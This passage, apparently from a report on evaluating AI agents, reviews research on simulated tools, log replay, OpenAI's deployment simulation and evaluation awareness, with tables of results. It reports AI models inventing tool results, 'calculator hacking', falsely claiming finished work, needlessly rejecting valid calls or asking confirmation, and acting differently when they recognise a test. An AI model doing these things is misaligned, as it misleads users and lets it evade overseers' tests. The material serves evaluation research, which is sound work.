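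In March 2025, much the same group (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tried to make simulation more accurate with training. For *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, they collected documentation from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services. They had a language model invent realistic situations for each service and write matching requests, then sent the requests to the real service and recorded the responses. They discarded most failed calls but kept about 10,000 that had failed because of missing or wrong parameters.

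GPT-4o wrote some of the resulting 95,872 request-response pairs, using ten real examples at a time, to cover services with few recorded calls. The researchers also used it to filter out real responses that did not match the documentation, because much of the documentation was poor and the mismatches could harm training. But the filter also removes undocumented behaviour, which accounts for much of the difference between a real service and a mock built on its documentation.

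The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 95,272 pairs to write a response from the documentation and the request. For 44,440 pairs, they also had OpenAI's o1-preview explain how the service probably worked, and trained Qwen2.5-7B to produce such explanations. They kept 600 pairs for testing. GPT-4o scored each simulator's responses for consistency with the documentation and the request.

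| Simulator | Successful calls, unseen services | Failing calls, unseen services | Successful calls, services with a medium amount of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.93 | 2.06 | 4.76 |
| o1-preview | 7.67 | 1.81 | 5.47 |
| Trained model | 6.86 | 8.28 | 8.63 |

*Scores out of 10.*

Of the three simulators, o1-preview was the best at simulating successful calls to unseen services and the worst at simulating failed ones. A tester who tried only valid calls would have chosen it. If the refund agent then forgot a required field, the simulator might wrongly report that the refund succeeded. This would hide the mistake and give the agent no chance to recover, so an agent that can recover would score no better than one that can't.

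Part of GPT-4o's low score may come from its instructions. The trained model's standard prompt includes instructions to leave the error field empty and return a useful answer even if the parameters are wrong, and the paper does not say whether GPT-4o received the same prompt. GPT-4o's score on failing calls rose to 3.72 when it first reasoned about how the service works. The trained model's advantage may also be narrower than it looks. On unseen services, its responses scored 89.9 out of 100 for word overlap with the real ones when calls failed, but only 35.6 when calls succeeded. Error messages on one marketplace probably follow a few common patterns, which a model can learn without learning how each service works. All of these models are now old, and a newer one with instructions to reject faulty calls might do much better, but the tester still has to check it on such calls.

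Guo and colleagues also tested three agents, each with two ways of searching for a solution, on 158 tasks. They ran the tests with the real services, with GPT-4o simulating the services, and with the trained model simulating them. Success rates with the trained simulator were close to those with the real services, but rates with GPT-4o were significantly lower, so a simulator that accepts faulty calls doesn't necessarily make tasks easier overall.

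This is better evidence than a judge's opinion of single responses, but it doesn't cover service failures, because the researchers removed every task in which a real service was unavailable. For one of their two measures, the grader judged only whether the final answer addressed the whole request, and was told to ignore factual accuracy except for severe errors. On that measure, an agent could therefore get the same score for an invented delivery date as for the real one.

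Their later results on the full benchmark show how too few simulated failures can distort a comparison. A search method that lets the agent go back and try another route had a smaller advantage over the simpler method than the researchers expected. They think this is because fewer simulated services failed, which left less to retry. A shop that used such a test to choose an agent design could underrate the one that copes best with unreliable services.

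### A correct reply with the wrong records

A response can be correct while the simulator's idea of the records is wrong. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, test the two separately. They took 400 calls from 167 environments that run as ordinary programs. For each call, a model receives the records before the call (s), the call itself (a) and the tool's code (c). It predicts the response and a list of changes to the records:

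(ô, Δ̂) = f(s, a, c), with ŝ′ = Apply(s, Δ̂).

The benchmark runs the real code to obtain the true response o and final records s′. The model's predicted response ô counts as correct only if it equals o, and its predicted records ŝ′ only if they equal s′. No language model is used for grading. The test is easier than ordinary simulation in one respect, because the model gets a correct copy of the records before every call and doesn't have to reconstruct them from the history.

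Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted the records correctly in 99–100% of calls that changed nothing, but in only 10–23% of calls that changed something. Turning on the models' reasoning modes raised the latter range to 19–25%. The researchers then built a larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes.

| Changes made by the call | Gemini 3.1 Pro: response exactly right | Gemini 3.1 Pro: records exactly right | All seven models: records exactly right |
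|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 81% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 90% | 39% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 96% | 30% | 0–30% |
| 5 | 87% | 5% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 89% | 24% | 6–24% |

Accuracy recovers somewhat at seven changes. In the original set, the researchers traced a similar recovery to repetitive calls, such as one that blocks a series of consecutive dates in a booking calendar. Calls that make several different changes at once are much harder. A refund, for example, may change the order's status, the customer's balance, the ledger and the stock count. If the simulator writes "refund accepted" but doesn't update the ledger, a second refund for the same order may also go through, and the agent can't detect the mistake from the first response.

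Such hidden errors were common. On calls with three or more changes, four of the seven models still gave a word-perfect response 50% to 64% of the times they got the records wrong.

The scoring is strict. In one example, a tool that verifies a one-time password changes five fields, including the time of the check. Qwen3.5 predicted all five changes but was 34 seconds out on the time, so its answer counted as wrong, although no model could have known the exact value. A missed field also does no harm if the agent never reads it, so the low scores exaggerate how often a simulator would mislead an agent. But unknowable values appear in only 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so the scores are still good evidence that a model can't be trusted to keep complicated records.

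The models also rejected valid calls. One call submitted three wildlife observations made more than 11 days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 declared ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 invalid. The tool's code contained no rule justifying either rejection. In another case, the records listed a task as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark it complete, saying it was already finished. Liu and colleagues think the model relied on its general knowledge of such software instead of the records it was given. When a simulator wrongly rejects calls, an agent might be blamed for failing a task that the simulator made impossible.

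Treating faulty calls as valid was less of a problem here. On 20 calls that the real code rejected, six of the seven models reproduced the exact error for 80% to 95% of them. The seventh, Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually left off the required wrapper around the message. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a simulator handles errors better when it can read the tool's code. In a study of replayed conversations, OpenAI gave a simulator both code and past responses.

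### Testing the simulator before the agent

Castellani and colleagues report much higher accuracy than Liu and colleagues, partly because they measure something different. To validate their simulator, they send each tool four kinds of call:

- a call with a missing parameter or one of the wrong type;
- a call in the right form that breaks one of the tool's rules or contradicts the hidden facts, such as a request for a customer who doesn't exist;
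- a valid call about something the hidden facts don't cover, for which the simulator must invent a reasonable response;
- a valid call whose correct response is already in the hidden facts.

A program can grade the fourth kind, but people or another language model have to grade the first three. Castellani and colleagues checked 200 responses to the first three kinds by hand and found 94% correct. A program found 98% of 498 responses to the fourth kind correct. The team also simulated 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools run as real code, and the simulator agreed with the code on 151 of 161 calls. Most of the disagreements arose from the order of checks, such as whether the tool verifies the login or the parameters first.

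The ACEBench comparison is the strongest of these results, because no language model wrote the correct answers. But it compares only what the agent would read, and accepts different wording with the same meaning. Liu and colleagues also compare everything that the call should have changed, so a simulator could do well on the ACEBench comparison and badly on theirs. As with hand-built mocks, small error rates add up over a long task. One task in SynthTools, a return and refund for two defective products, takes eight calls. If each response had an independent 6% chance of error, about 61% of runs (0.94⁸) would have no simulator errors.

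For the full collection, a language model judged eight to ten test responses per tool, and the researchers removed about 14% of the original 85,447 tools as unreliable. In an earlier check against known results, the judge had been right in 680 of 698 cases. The filter leaves better simulations, but also a collection of services that language models can easily imitate. Filtering hardly changed the number and types of parameters, which is reassuring, but this doesn't show whether it removed more of the tools with complicated records, which Liu and colleagues found hardest.

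### When language models write the tools, the tasks and the grades

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a benchmark built at Dialpad, a company whose software handles customer calls. The benchmark uses stand-ins for 281 tools from the company's production catalogue. A language model writes the stand-ins' responses to fit each scenario, and the system around it checks inputs, keeps a history and can inject failures.

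| Part of the benchmark | Played or written by |
|---|---|
| Procedures and scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from real call transcripts |
| Trial conversations used to select scenarios | GPT-5.5 |
| Ratings of the trial conversations | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Customer | Gemma-4-31B |
| Graders | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B |
| Agents under test | 17 models, including GPT-5 |

Such a design risks circular validation, in which language models confirm each other's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly assumes that a shop can always cancel a bank transfer. It may write a task that relies on cancellation, play a bank that allows it, and give full marks to an agent that promises it to the customer. The agent would pass the test but still fail with a real bank. Using different models for each part helps only if they don't share the assumption, and they might. In the wildlife example,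 three models from different companies invented the same rule about latitudes.

Selection can have a similar effect. Laskar and colleagues generated 1,800 scenarios and kept 500 that GPT-5.5 had handled successfully. This removes broken scenarios, but it can also remove sound ones that GPT-5.5 failed. The best agent, GPT-5.4, is also an OpenAI model. However, the selection can't have favoured all of OpenAI's models equally, because GPT-5 scored well below two of Google's.

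The graders disagreed about how good the agents were. GPT-5.5 passed 33.8% of GPT-5.4's conversations, while Gemma-4-31B passed 58.6%. Average agreement between pairs of graders was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 may also have graded its own conversations leniently. It and GPT-5.5 gave pass rates within about 3 percentage points of each other for each of the five agents with the highest average scores, but GPT-5 passed 22.6% of its own conversations and GPT-5.5 passed only 13.0% of them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 25.8% of them, so GPT-5.5 may just have graded them harshly.

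All five graders ranked the same three agents highest, in the same order, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than any single pass rate. But they all graded the same conversations, which used the same simulated tools. If a tool wrongly rejected a valid call, all five graders treated the rejection as genuine. Comparing graders can therefore reveal problems with the grading, but not whether the simulated service behaved realistically.

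A rule-based check gave much higher pass rates, 90.6% for GPT-5.4 and 86.8% for Ministral-8B, a small open model that the graders passed only 10.8% of the time. The check tests whether the agent called the required tools, recovered from any call to an unavailable one, and ended the conversation. Unlike τ-bench's grader, it doesn't compare the final records with the correct ones.

### Ways out of the circle

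The most direct remedy is to include evidence that no language model produced. Laskar and colleagues started from about 350,000 real call transcripts and had experts review the 130 resulting procedures, 80 of which passed. This makes the tasks more likely to resemble real work, but it doesn't verify the tools' responses. To verify those, the tester needs recorded responses from the real service or code that can be run. Liu and colleagues use code to label their test. They also trained a small model as a simulator and used it in a pipeline that generates new environments. With this simulator, the pipeline produced 204 environments that passed the quality filter, compared with 191 for the original. They acknowledge that this result is partly circular, because the filter's data overlapped with the kind of data they had trained the simulator on.

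SynthTools stores a correct tool call for each step of a task, so a program can help grade the agent by comparing its calls and the final records with the stored ones. A language model also proposed the stored answers, so an expert should still check a sample.

Testers can also change the simulator and see whether the results hold. Guo and colleagues did this with two versions of GPT-4 Turbo at two settings for randomness, and each agent's score changed by only a few points. A model from another company would have been a harder test, because versions of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

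For the refund agent, the best remedy is probably to have a short program keep the orders and payments, as in a hand-built mock, and have the language model write only free text, such as a supplier's email or a colleague's note. This brings back some of the programming that simulation was supposed to avoid, but only for the records used to judge the agent. If the agent appears to pay the wrong person on a fully simulated service, the tester should repeat the decisive calls on a service that runs as code before blaming the agent.

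## Can records of past use replace live use?

A shop that has run a refund agent for some months can test a new version on responses from its logs instead of inventing them all. The logs contain what the real payment provider returned and what real customers wrote. But those responses followed from the old agent's actions, and the new agent may act differently.

### Replaying recorded responses

In plain replay, software saves each call the agent makes in live use, together with the service's response. During a later test, the harness looks up each new call among the saved ones and returns the stored response. No service runs, so the test takes few resources and is harmless, and the responses are the same every time.

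Suppose the old agent dealt with the broken headphones by reading order 1047 and then refunding €60. The new agent also reads order 1047, and the harness returns the stored response. The new agent then checks whether a colleague has already refunded the order. The old agent never made that call, so the harness has no stored response to return.

The tester can stop a replay as soon as the new run diverges from the recorded one. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that does this by ending the replay with an error. Stopping there keeps invented responses out of the test, but a new agent that diverges because it is more careful than the old one gets no verdict. If the tester then discards the stopped runs, only those in which the new agent behaved most like the old one remain, so the results will understate how much has changed.

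When there is no stored response, another option is to call the real service. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), a system that trains a model to detect misinformation with search and image-analysis tools, does this. A live call is harmless if it runs a search, but not if it issues a refund.

A language model can also write a response when no recorded one matches the agent's request. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for travel planning, collected a large stock of responses in advance, but exact matches still failed because agents phrase the same request in slightly different ways, for example with more decimal places in a coordinate. When a call has no exact match, the benchmark retrieves the eight most similar stored calls and has a language model write a response based on them. That response is simulated, so it carries the same risk of invented records as other simulated responses. The benchmark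 also logs these calls so that researchers can later send them to the real service and store the true responses.

Even when a request exactly matches a recorded one, the recorded response can be wrong, because the right response may depend on earlier calls. A request to list the refunds for order 1047 should return nothing before the agent issues a refund and one entry afterwards. *MM-VeriAgent* avoids this problem because its tools keep no state and take fixed arguments, so a tool's output depends only on the image and text under examination. Five recorded runs per example were enough to cover every call during training, and reusing their results cut the time per example from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds. *TVCACHE* (2026), which stores results for tools that do keep state, reuses a result only if the earlier calls also match, ignoring any that developers have marked as not changing state. Otherwise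 it may have to run the whole sequence again in a fresh sandbox.

That last step is a different kind of replay, which repeats the recorded actions instead of the recorded responses. *AJ-Bench* (2026) uses it to rebuild the final state of past runs so that a grading agent can inspect the files and programs directly. The shop could do the same with its mock payment service, but only if the mock responds correctly to those actions.

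### Testing a fix against a recorded incident

Plain replay works best when the agent's code has changed and its model has not. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records each model call, tool call and routing decision, and lets a developer choose which to replay and which to run live with new code. Chawla and Koul tested it on six simple incidents. In one, an agent had used the order's identifier as the refund amount, so order 1047, for example, would be refunded €1,047. The fix was a cap on refunds in the payment tool.

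If the test replays everything, including the tool's old response, the new cap never runs. In all six incidents, such a test failed the faulty code, the fixed code and harmless edits alike. A test that replayed only the model's original request and ran the tool live failed the faulty code and passed the rest.

They then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools to see which the tests would catch. Full replay caught none, and the mixed method caught 51. Another 110 did not change the tool's decision on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. For instance, changing "more than €100" to "€100 or more" has no effect on a request for €1,047. Each recording tests only one input, so a shop would need other tests to find faults near the limit.

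The tool raises an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the recording. This catches some cases where the new code takes a different path, but not those where the same steps occur in a different order. The benchmark used fixed stand-ins for the models, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how well it handles a real model's varying output.

Records of past use can be replayed to compare models if the question is narrow enough. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the same tool results that an old model received during past investigations, then checking whether it reaches the same observations and verdict. This tests how the new model interprets evidence, but not whether it would have gathered the right evidence itself. Agreement with the old verdict also doesn't show that the new one is correct.

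A tester can see what a new model would do next only by letting it depart from the recording. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) replays a run up to a chosen point, checking that each call matches the recording, and then runs the rest live. Researchers at OpenAI have used a similar idea to forecast how a model will behave after release.

### Deployment simulation step by step

A behaviour test should cover the situations that arise in ordinary use, and past conversations are a sample of them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use such a sample in five steps.

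1. They take recent conversations with the current model, Y, and pick user messages uniformly at random. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. The candidate model, X, writes the next response in an environment that resembles the production one.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
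4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix a grading procedure and measure how often it occurs in the new responses. They freeze this rate as the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same procedure to real conversations with X and compare the two rates.

They write r_c(X→Y) for the rate of misbehaviour c when X continues conversations that began with Y, and r_c(X) for the rate when X is in use itself. The forecast is that

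r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X→Y).

If the shop regenerated 8,000 responses with its new agent and 24 of them contained a refund without an identity check, r_c(X→Y) would be 0.3%. The shop would expect about 30 such responses in every 10,000 after the switch.

The method regenerates only one response per conversation because the rest of the old conversation would often no longer fit. For example, if the old agent asked for an order number and the new one asks for an email address, the customer's recorded reply answers the wrong question. A simulated user could continue the conversation, but in preliminary experiments Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

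They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. The conversations came from four releases of "Thinking" models between August 2025 and March 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The sample excluded business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with file attachments. They used a GPT-5 grader to detect 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or extremism. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming that unfinished work was done.

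### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first compared deployment simulation with "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave and that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. In comparable cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time (12 of 13) and challenging prompts 54% of the time (7 of 13). Across all tracked categories, including those with no challenging prompts, simulation was right in 84% of cases with a change of that size.

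Three of the six failures of challenging prompts were for extremism, where the prompts had produced no violations from any model and so gave no direction. Without those three, simulation scores 9 of 10 and challenging prompts score 7 of 10. Simulation's advantage was also smaller when the researchers included small changes, at 20 of 27 against 16 of 27. Simulation did better each time, but there were few cases.

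A harder comparison is with the assumption that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their forecasts with the rates they had measured for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast p against the K cases of misbehaviour found among N real responses with

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is smallest when p equals the observed rate. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was no lower (p = 0.66). Its forecasts were therefore no better overall than the old rates, which cost nothing to obtain. The table shows some of the individual results.

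| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for invented tool results was very accurate, and nobody could have derived it from the old rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was for a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

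Williams and colleagues point out that simulation predicted the new rates better than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The larger changes matter most for a decision about release. However, before release the tester sees only that a forecast differs from the old rate, not whether the real rate will change. In five categories the forecast for GPT-5.4 was at least twice or at most half the old rate, and in two of these, calculator hacking and fabricated facts, the real rate moved in the opposite direction.

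The predictions of direction were more reliable partly because they compared simulated rates for both the old and new models. If the simulation makes a misbehaviour look half as common as it is, it probably does so for both models, and the error cancels. A shop that wants to know whether its new agent is worse than the old one should therefore simulate both on the same conversations. Comparing a simulated rate for one with a measured rate for the other would mix the change in behaviour with the simulation's bias.

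OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a modest median error for forecasts across the releases, a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might have had a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because fabricated facts are far more common than extremism in every release, so the old rates would probably correlate well with the real ones too.

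The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. They revised the forecasts afterwards, once they had improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective, and so was the audit's main success. The audit found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour had first appeared. The team already knew about the behaviour, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that an audit would catch something rarer.

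### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people start different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations as well as those of GPT-5.2. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate is then a product:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)].

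In the first bracket, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference from 1 comes from the environment or chance. In the second, only the conversation openings differ. The two effects can offset each other. If the environment halves a rate and the older openings raise it by 60%, the forecast is only 20% too low.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they obtained the model's responses with different software from the production system, which they say they have since corrected. Behaviour involving the browser tool may be especially sensitive to such differences. The openings mattered less, probably because people asked successive GPT-5 models for much the same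 things. A release that attracts new users or new kinds of work could reverse this.

Rates also varied a good deal while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between releases, although this comparison is uncertain because the system prompt changed during those periods. Taking openings only from the most recent weeks may therefore improve the forecasts.

A shop can measure the simulated environment's error before it changes anything. It has its current agent continue a sample of its own past conversations, then compares the simulated responses with the real ones. If the agent skips the identity check in 0.3% of real responses but 0.05% of simulated ones, the simulation is not yet accurate enough for testing how often a new agent skips that check.

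### Continuing the work of a coding agent

A recorded chat contains most of what a model needs for its next response, but an agent's next step may depend on files, databases and network services that have changed since the recording. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) replays real agent sessions among other conversations. It keeps the earlier tool calls in the history, but the users' computers are not available, so the model has no working tools and can only write its next message.

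Williams and colleagues tried to restore the ability to act. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex running on GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn. Letting an unreleased model loose on live systems could have caused the very harm they wanted to forecast, so a second model, GPT-5.4, played the tools. It had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result for an identical call, adapt the result for a similar one, and reproduce failures such as a lost connection;
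- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run harmless commands and return the real output;
- a searchable database of calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services, to find out what they would have returned.

The researchers then showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the opening of a session and two versions of its final turn, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, almost the 50% that guessing would produce. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and combining them helped more.

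This means that one judge could not tell the versions apart. The same model simulated the tools and judged the result, so it may have missed faults that another judge would notice, although the researchers improved the instructions for both roles over eight rounds. Like the people who compared responses for Guo and colleagues, the judge had no way to check a plausible response against the real service. If the simulator reports that a test file passed when it would have failed, the session still looks normal, but the agent may then do something it would not have done if it had seen the failure.

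The more relevant check compares how often the agent misbehaves in the simulation with how often it does in reality. When GPT-5.4 redid the final turns of its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the error bars. This is good evidence, but the case is favourable because a model that repeats its own work is likely to make many of the same calls, for which the simulator has the original responses. A new model may make different calls, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes the original session less useful. They also predicted rates for GPT-5.5, which were higher than GPT-5.4's in most categories, but the paper does not compare them with rates measured after GPT-5.5 was deployed.

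For the refund agent, the closest equivalent is a copy of the order database from the time of each conversation. If the shop keeps only the current database, order 1047 will already show a refund, and a new agent that correctly declines to refund it again will appear to have failed the customer.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations. To test whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to publication in return for free access to the ChatGPT models of the time. The researchers used each of three newer models to regenerate the final response in 100,000 of these conversations.

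The forecasts missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough idea of which faults are common and which are rare, but should not rely on these conversations to detect a small difference between two models.

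The old conversations are least useful for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large as in other categories for the six most closely related to agents' work, such as false claims to have completed a task. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average error they report for all forms of misalignment. They may have averaged the two in different ways, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. A difference is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

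A model's private reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake, but outsiders also usually can't see it. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Companies can't share their users' data with each other, but public conversations allow comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and an OpenAI model judged whether each response was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. Everyday faults might predict serious ones, or common faults, such as made-up facts, might determine most of the Petri score too. The researchers say they don't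 know which explanation is right.

OpenAI regenerated the responses with the same safety software it uses in production, and it could check the results against private data. An auditor who uses WildChat without the developer's help, reaching the model through an ordinary developer account, may get responses from a different setup and can't measure the difference.

### What past conversations cannot contain

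Past conversations contain few rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for their share of the total. If refunds above €100 make up 5% of the shop's conversations, the shop could draw half its sample from them and calculate

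r = 0.05 × r(above €100) + 0.95 × r(other).

This gives a more precise rate for large refunds from the same number of runs, but only if the tester knows which cases are risky.

Old openings also can't show what people will do with a new ability. If the new agent can change delivery addresses, no past customer will have tried to use it to redirect somebody else's parcel. A tester has to write such cases by hand or wait for live use. Each opening also contains the old agent's messages, so the new agent continues a conversation that the old agent shaped. If the new agent tends to give in a little more with each complaint, a tester would see that only by letting it conduct the whole conversation.

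Finally, OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, with data that nobody else can examine. The paper does disclose that the team corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, and that each correction made the method look worse compared with a simpler forecast. But OpenAI used the same grader to measure both the forecast and the outcome. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie, it will probably miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate because both rates are equally too low. A shop that copies the method can guard against this by having its staff read a random sample of the responses that the grader passed, from both the simulation and live use.

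## Does the agent notice that the setting is artificial, and does it act differently?

Besides helping with forecasting, replaying real conversations gives the agent little reason to suspect a test, because the conversations began in ordinary use. An agent that does suspect a test may follow rules it would break in live use, or take risks it would avoid if it expected real consequences. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell tests from deployment and to adapt behaviour accordingly. The two parts need separate evidence, because an agent can notice a test without changing its behaviour.

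### Three questions

A tester can ask three things about an agent's awareness.

- Can the agent tell? The tester shows it records of tests and of real use and asks which is which.
- Does it say so unprompted? The tester searches its messages and its private reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer, for remarks about a test.
- Does it act differently? The tester changes the evidence that the setting is real or artificial, and compares what the agent does.

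A simple formula connects the answers. Let w be the share of test runs in which the agent takes the setting for a test, and v the share of live runs in which it makes the same assumption, wrongly. Let b₁ be the rate of some act when the agent assumes a test, and b₀ the rate when it assumes the setting is real. If nothing else differs between the test and live use, then

test rate − live rate = (w − v)(b₁ − b₀).

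Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check in 2% of runs when it believes the customer is real, and in 0.2% when it assumes it is being tested. If it assumes a test in 80% of test runs and 5% of live ones, it will skip the check in 0.56% of test runs and 1.91% of live runs. The two rates would be the same if the agent assumed a test equally often in both settings, or if that assumption didn't affect its behaviour. If the agent skipped the check more often when it assumed a test, because no real money seemed to be at stake, the test would overstate the live rate.

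### How testers measure recognition

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describe two ways to check whether a model can recognise a test. In a pairwise comparison, the model reads two transcripts and says which is more likely to come from a test. In after-the-fact questioning, the tester loads a finished run into the model's context, as if the model had just completed it, and asks whether it was a test.

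Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use a pairwise measure called the realism win rate. The model under test reads one test transcript and one real transcript and ranks them by realism. The rate is

W = (pairs in which the test ranks as more realistic) / (all pairs).

One way to measure a test's realism is to pair it with a real conversation and ask a model which is more realistic. A model that cannot tell them apart should choose the test in about 50% of pairs, and one that spots the test every time would never choose it. A high rate can mean that the test is realistic or that the model is a poor judge. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, ranked ordinary tests as more realistic in 66% of pairs.

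Testers usually have another language model read the transcripts for unprompted remarks about being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They consider prompted recognition closer to an upper bound, because the question prompts the model to look for clues.

Unprompted rates are also hard to compare between companies. Souly and colleagues found no remarks about testing from GPT-5, but they could read the Claude models' private reasoning and not GPT-5's. Even a summary of the reasoning may leave out some signs of awareness. *Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how models' own values bias their answers, reports higher awareness scores for Claude Opus 4.8 when the grader read the full reasoning than when it read a summary.

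### Real conversations, replays and conventional tests

In their work on deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues applied three measures of awareness to GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations, replays in which GPT-5.2 rewrote the last response of its own past conversations, and conventional tests. The conventional tests, some public and some private, covered scheming, cheating on coding tasks, software engineering and mathematics. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 were the detectors.

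| What the detector looked for | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the transcript comes from a test, when asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Unprompted reasoning about being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about how someone oversees or grades the model | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The rates for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations on all three measures. The detector therefore flagged at most about 14% of replays as tests, compared with nearly all conventional tests.

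The detector's reasoning suggests it relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it flagged came from people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork, so some of those flags were arguably correct.

The comparison somewhat favours replays, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model that continues an older model's conversations may notice that the earlier replies don't resemble its own. The conversations were also chats, which contain fewer simulated parts than an agent's work, and an agent can inspect those parts by looking at files or by querying a service twice and comparing the answers.

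### Clues in the environment and clues in the task

A refund agent might recognise a test because the order database contains only twelve orders, or because a customer offers it a share of a fraudulent refund. A tester can fix clues in the environment, such as the small database, but the offer has to stay because it is part of the task, and the test measures how the agent responds to it.

Souly and colleagues separated the two kinds of clue by holding the task constant. They collected real sessions in which UK AISI staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarise what each user wanted. They ran the same tasks in a test environment, with a second model simulating the user and the tools. If a model can distinguish the original sessions from the re-creations, the clue must be mainly in the environment.

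On these ordinary tasks, the best model identified the re-creation in 62% of pairs, and most did worse than chance. The models did much better on test scenarios where they could sabotage AI safety research. In explaining their answers, they often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject. The researchers found no sabotage, but these results make it harder to say what the agents would do in real work.

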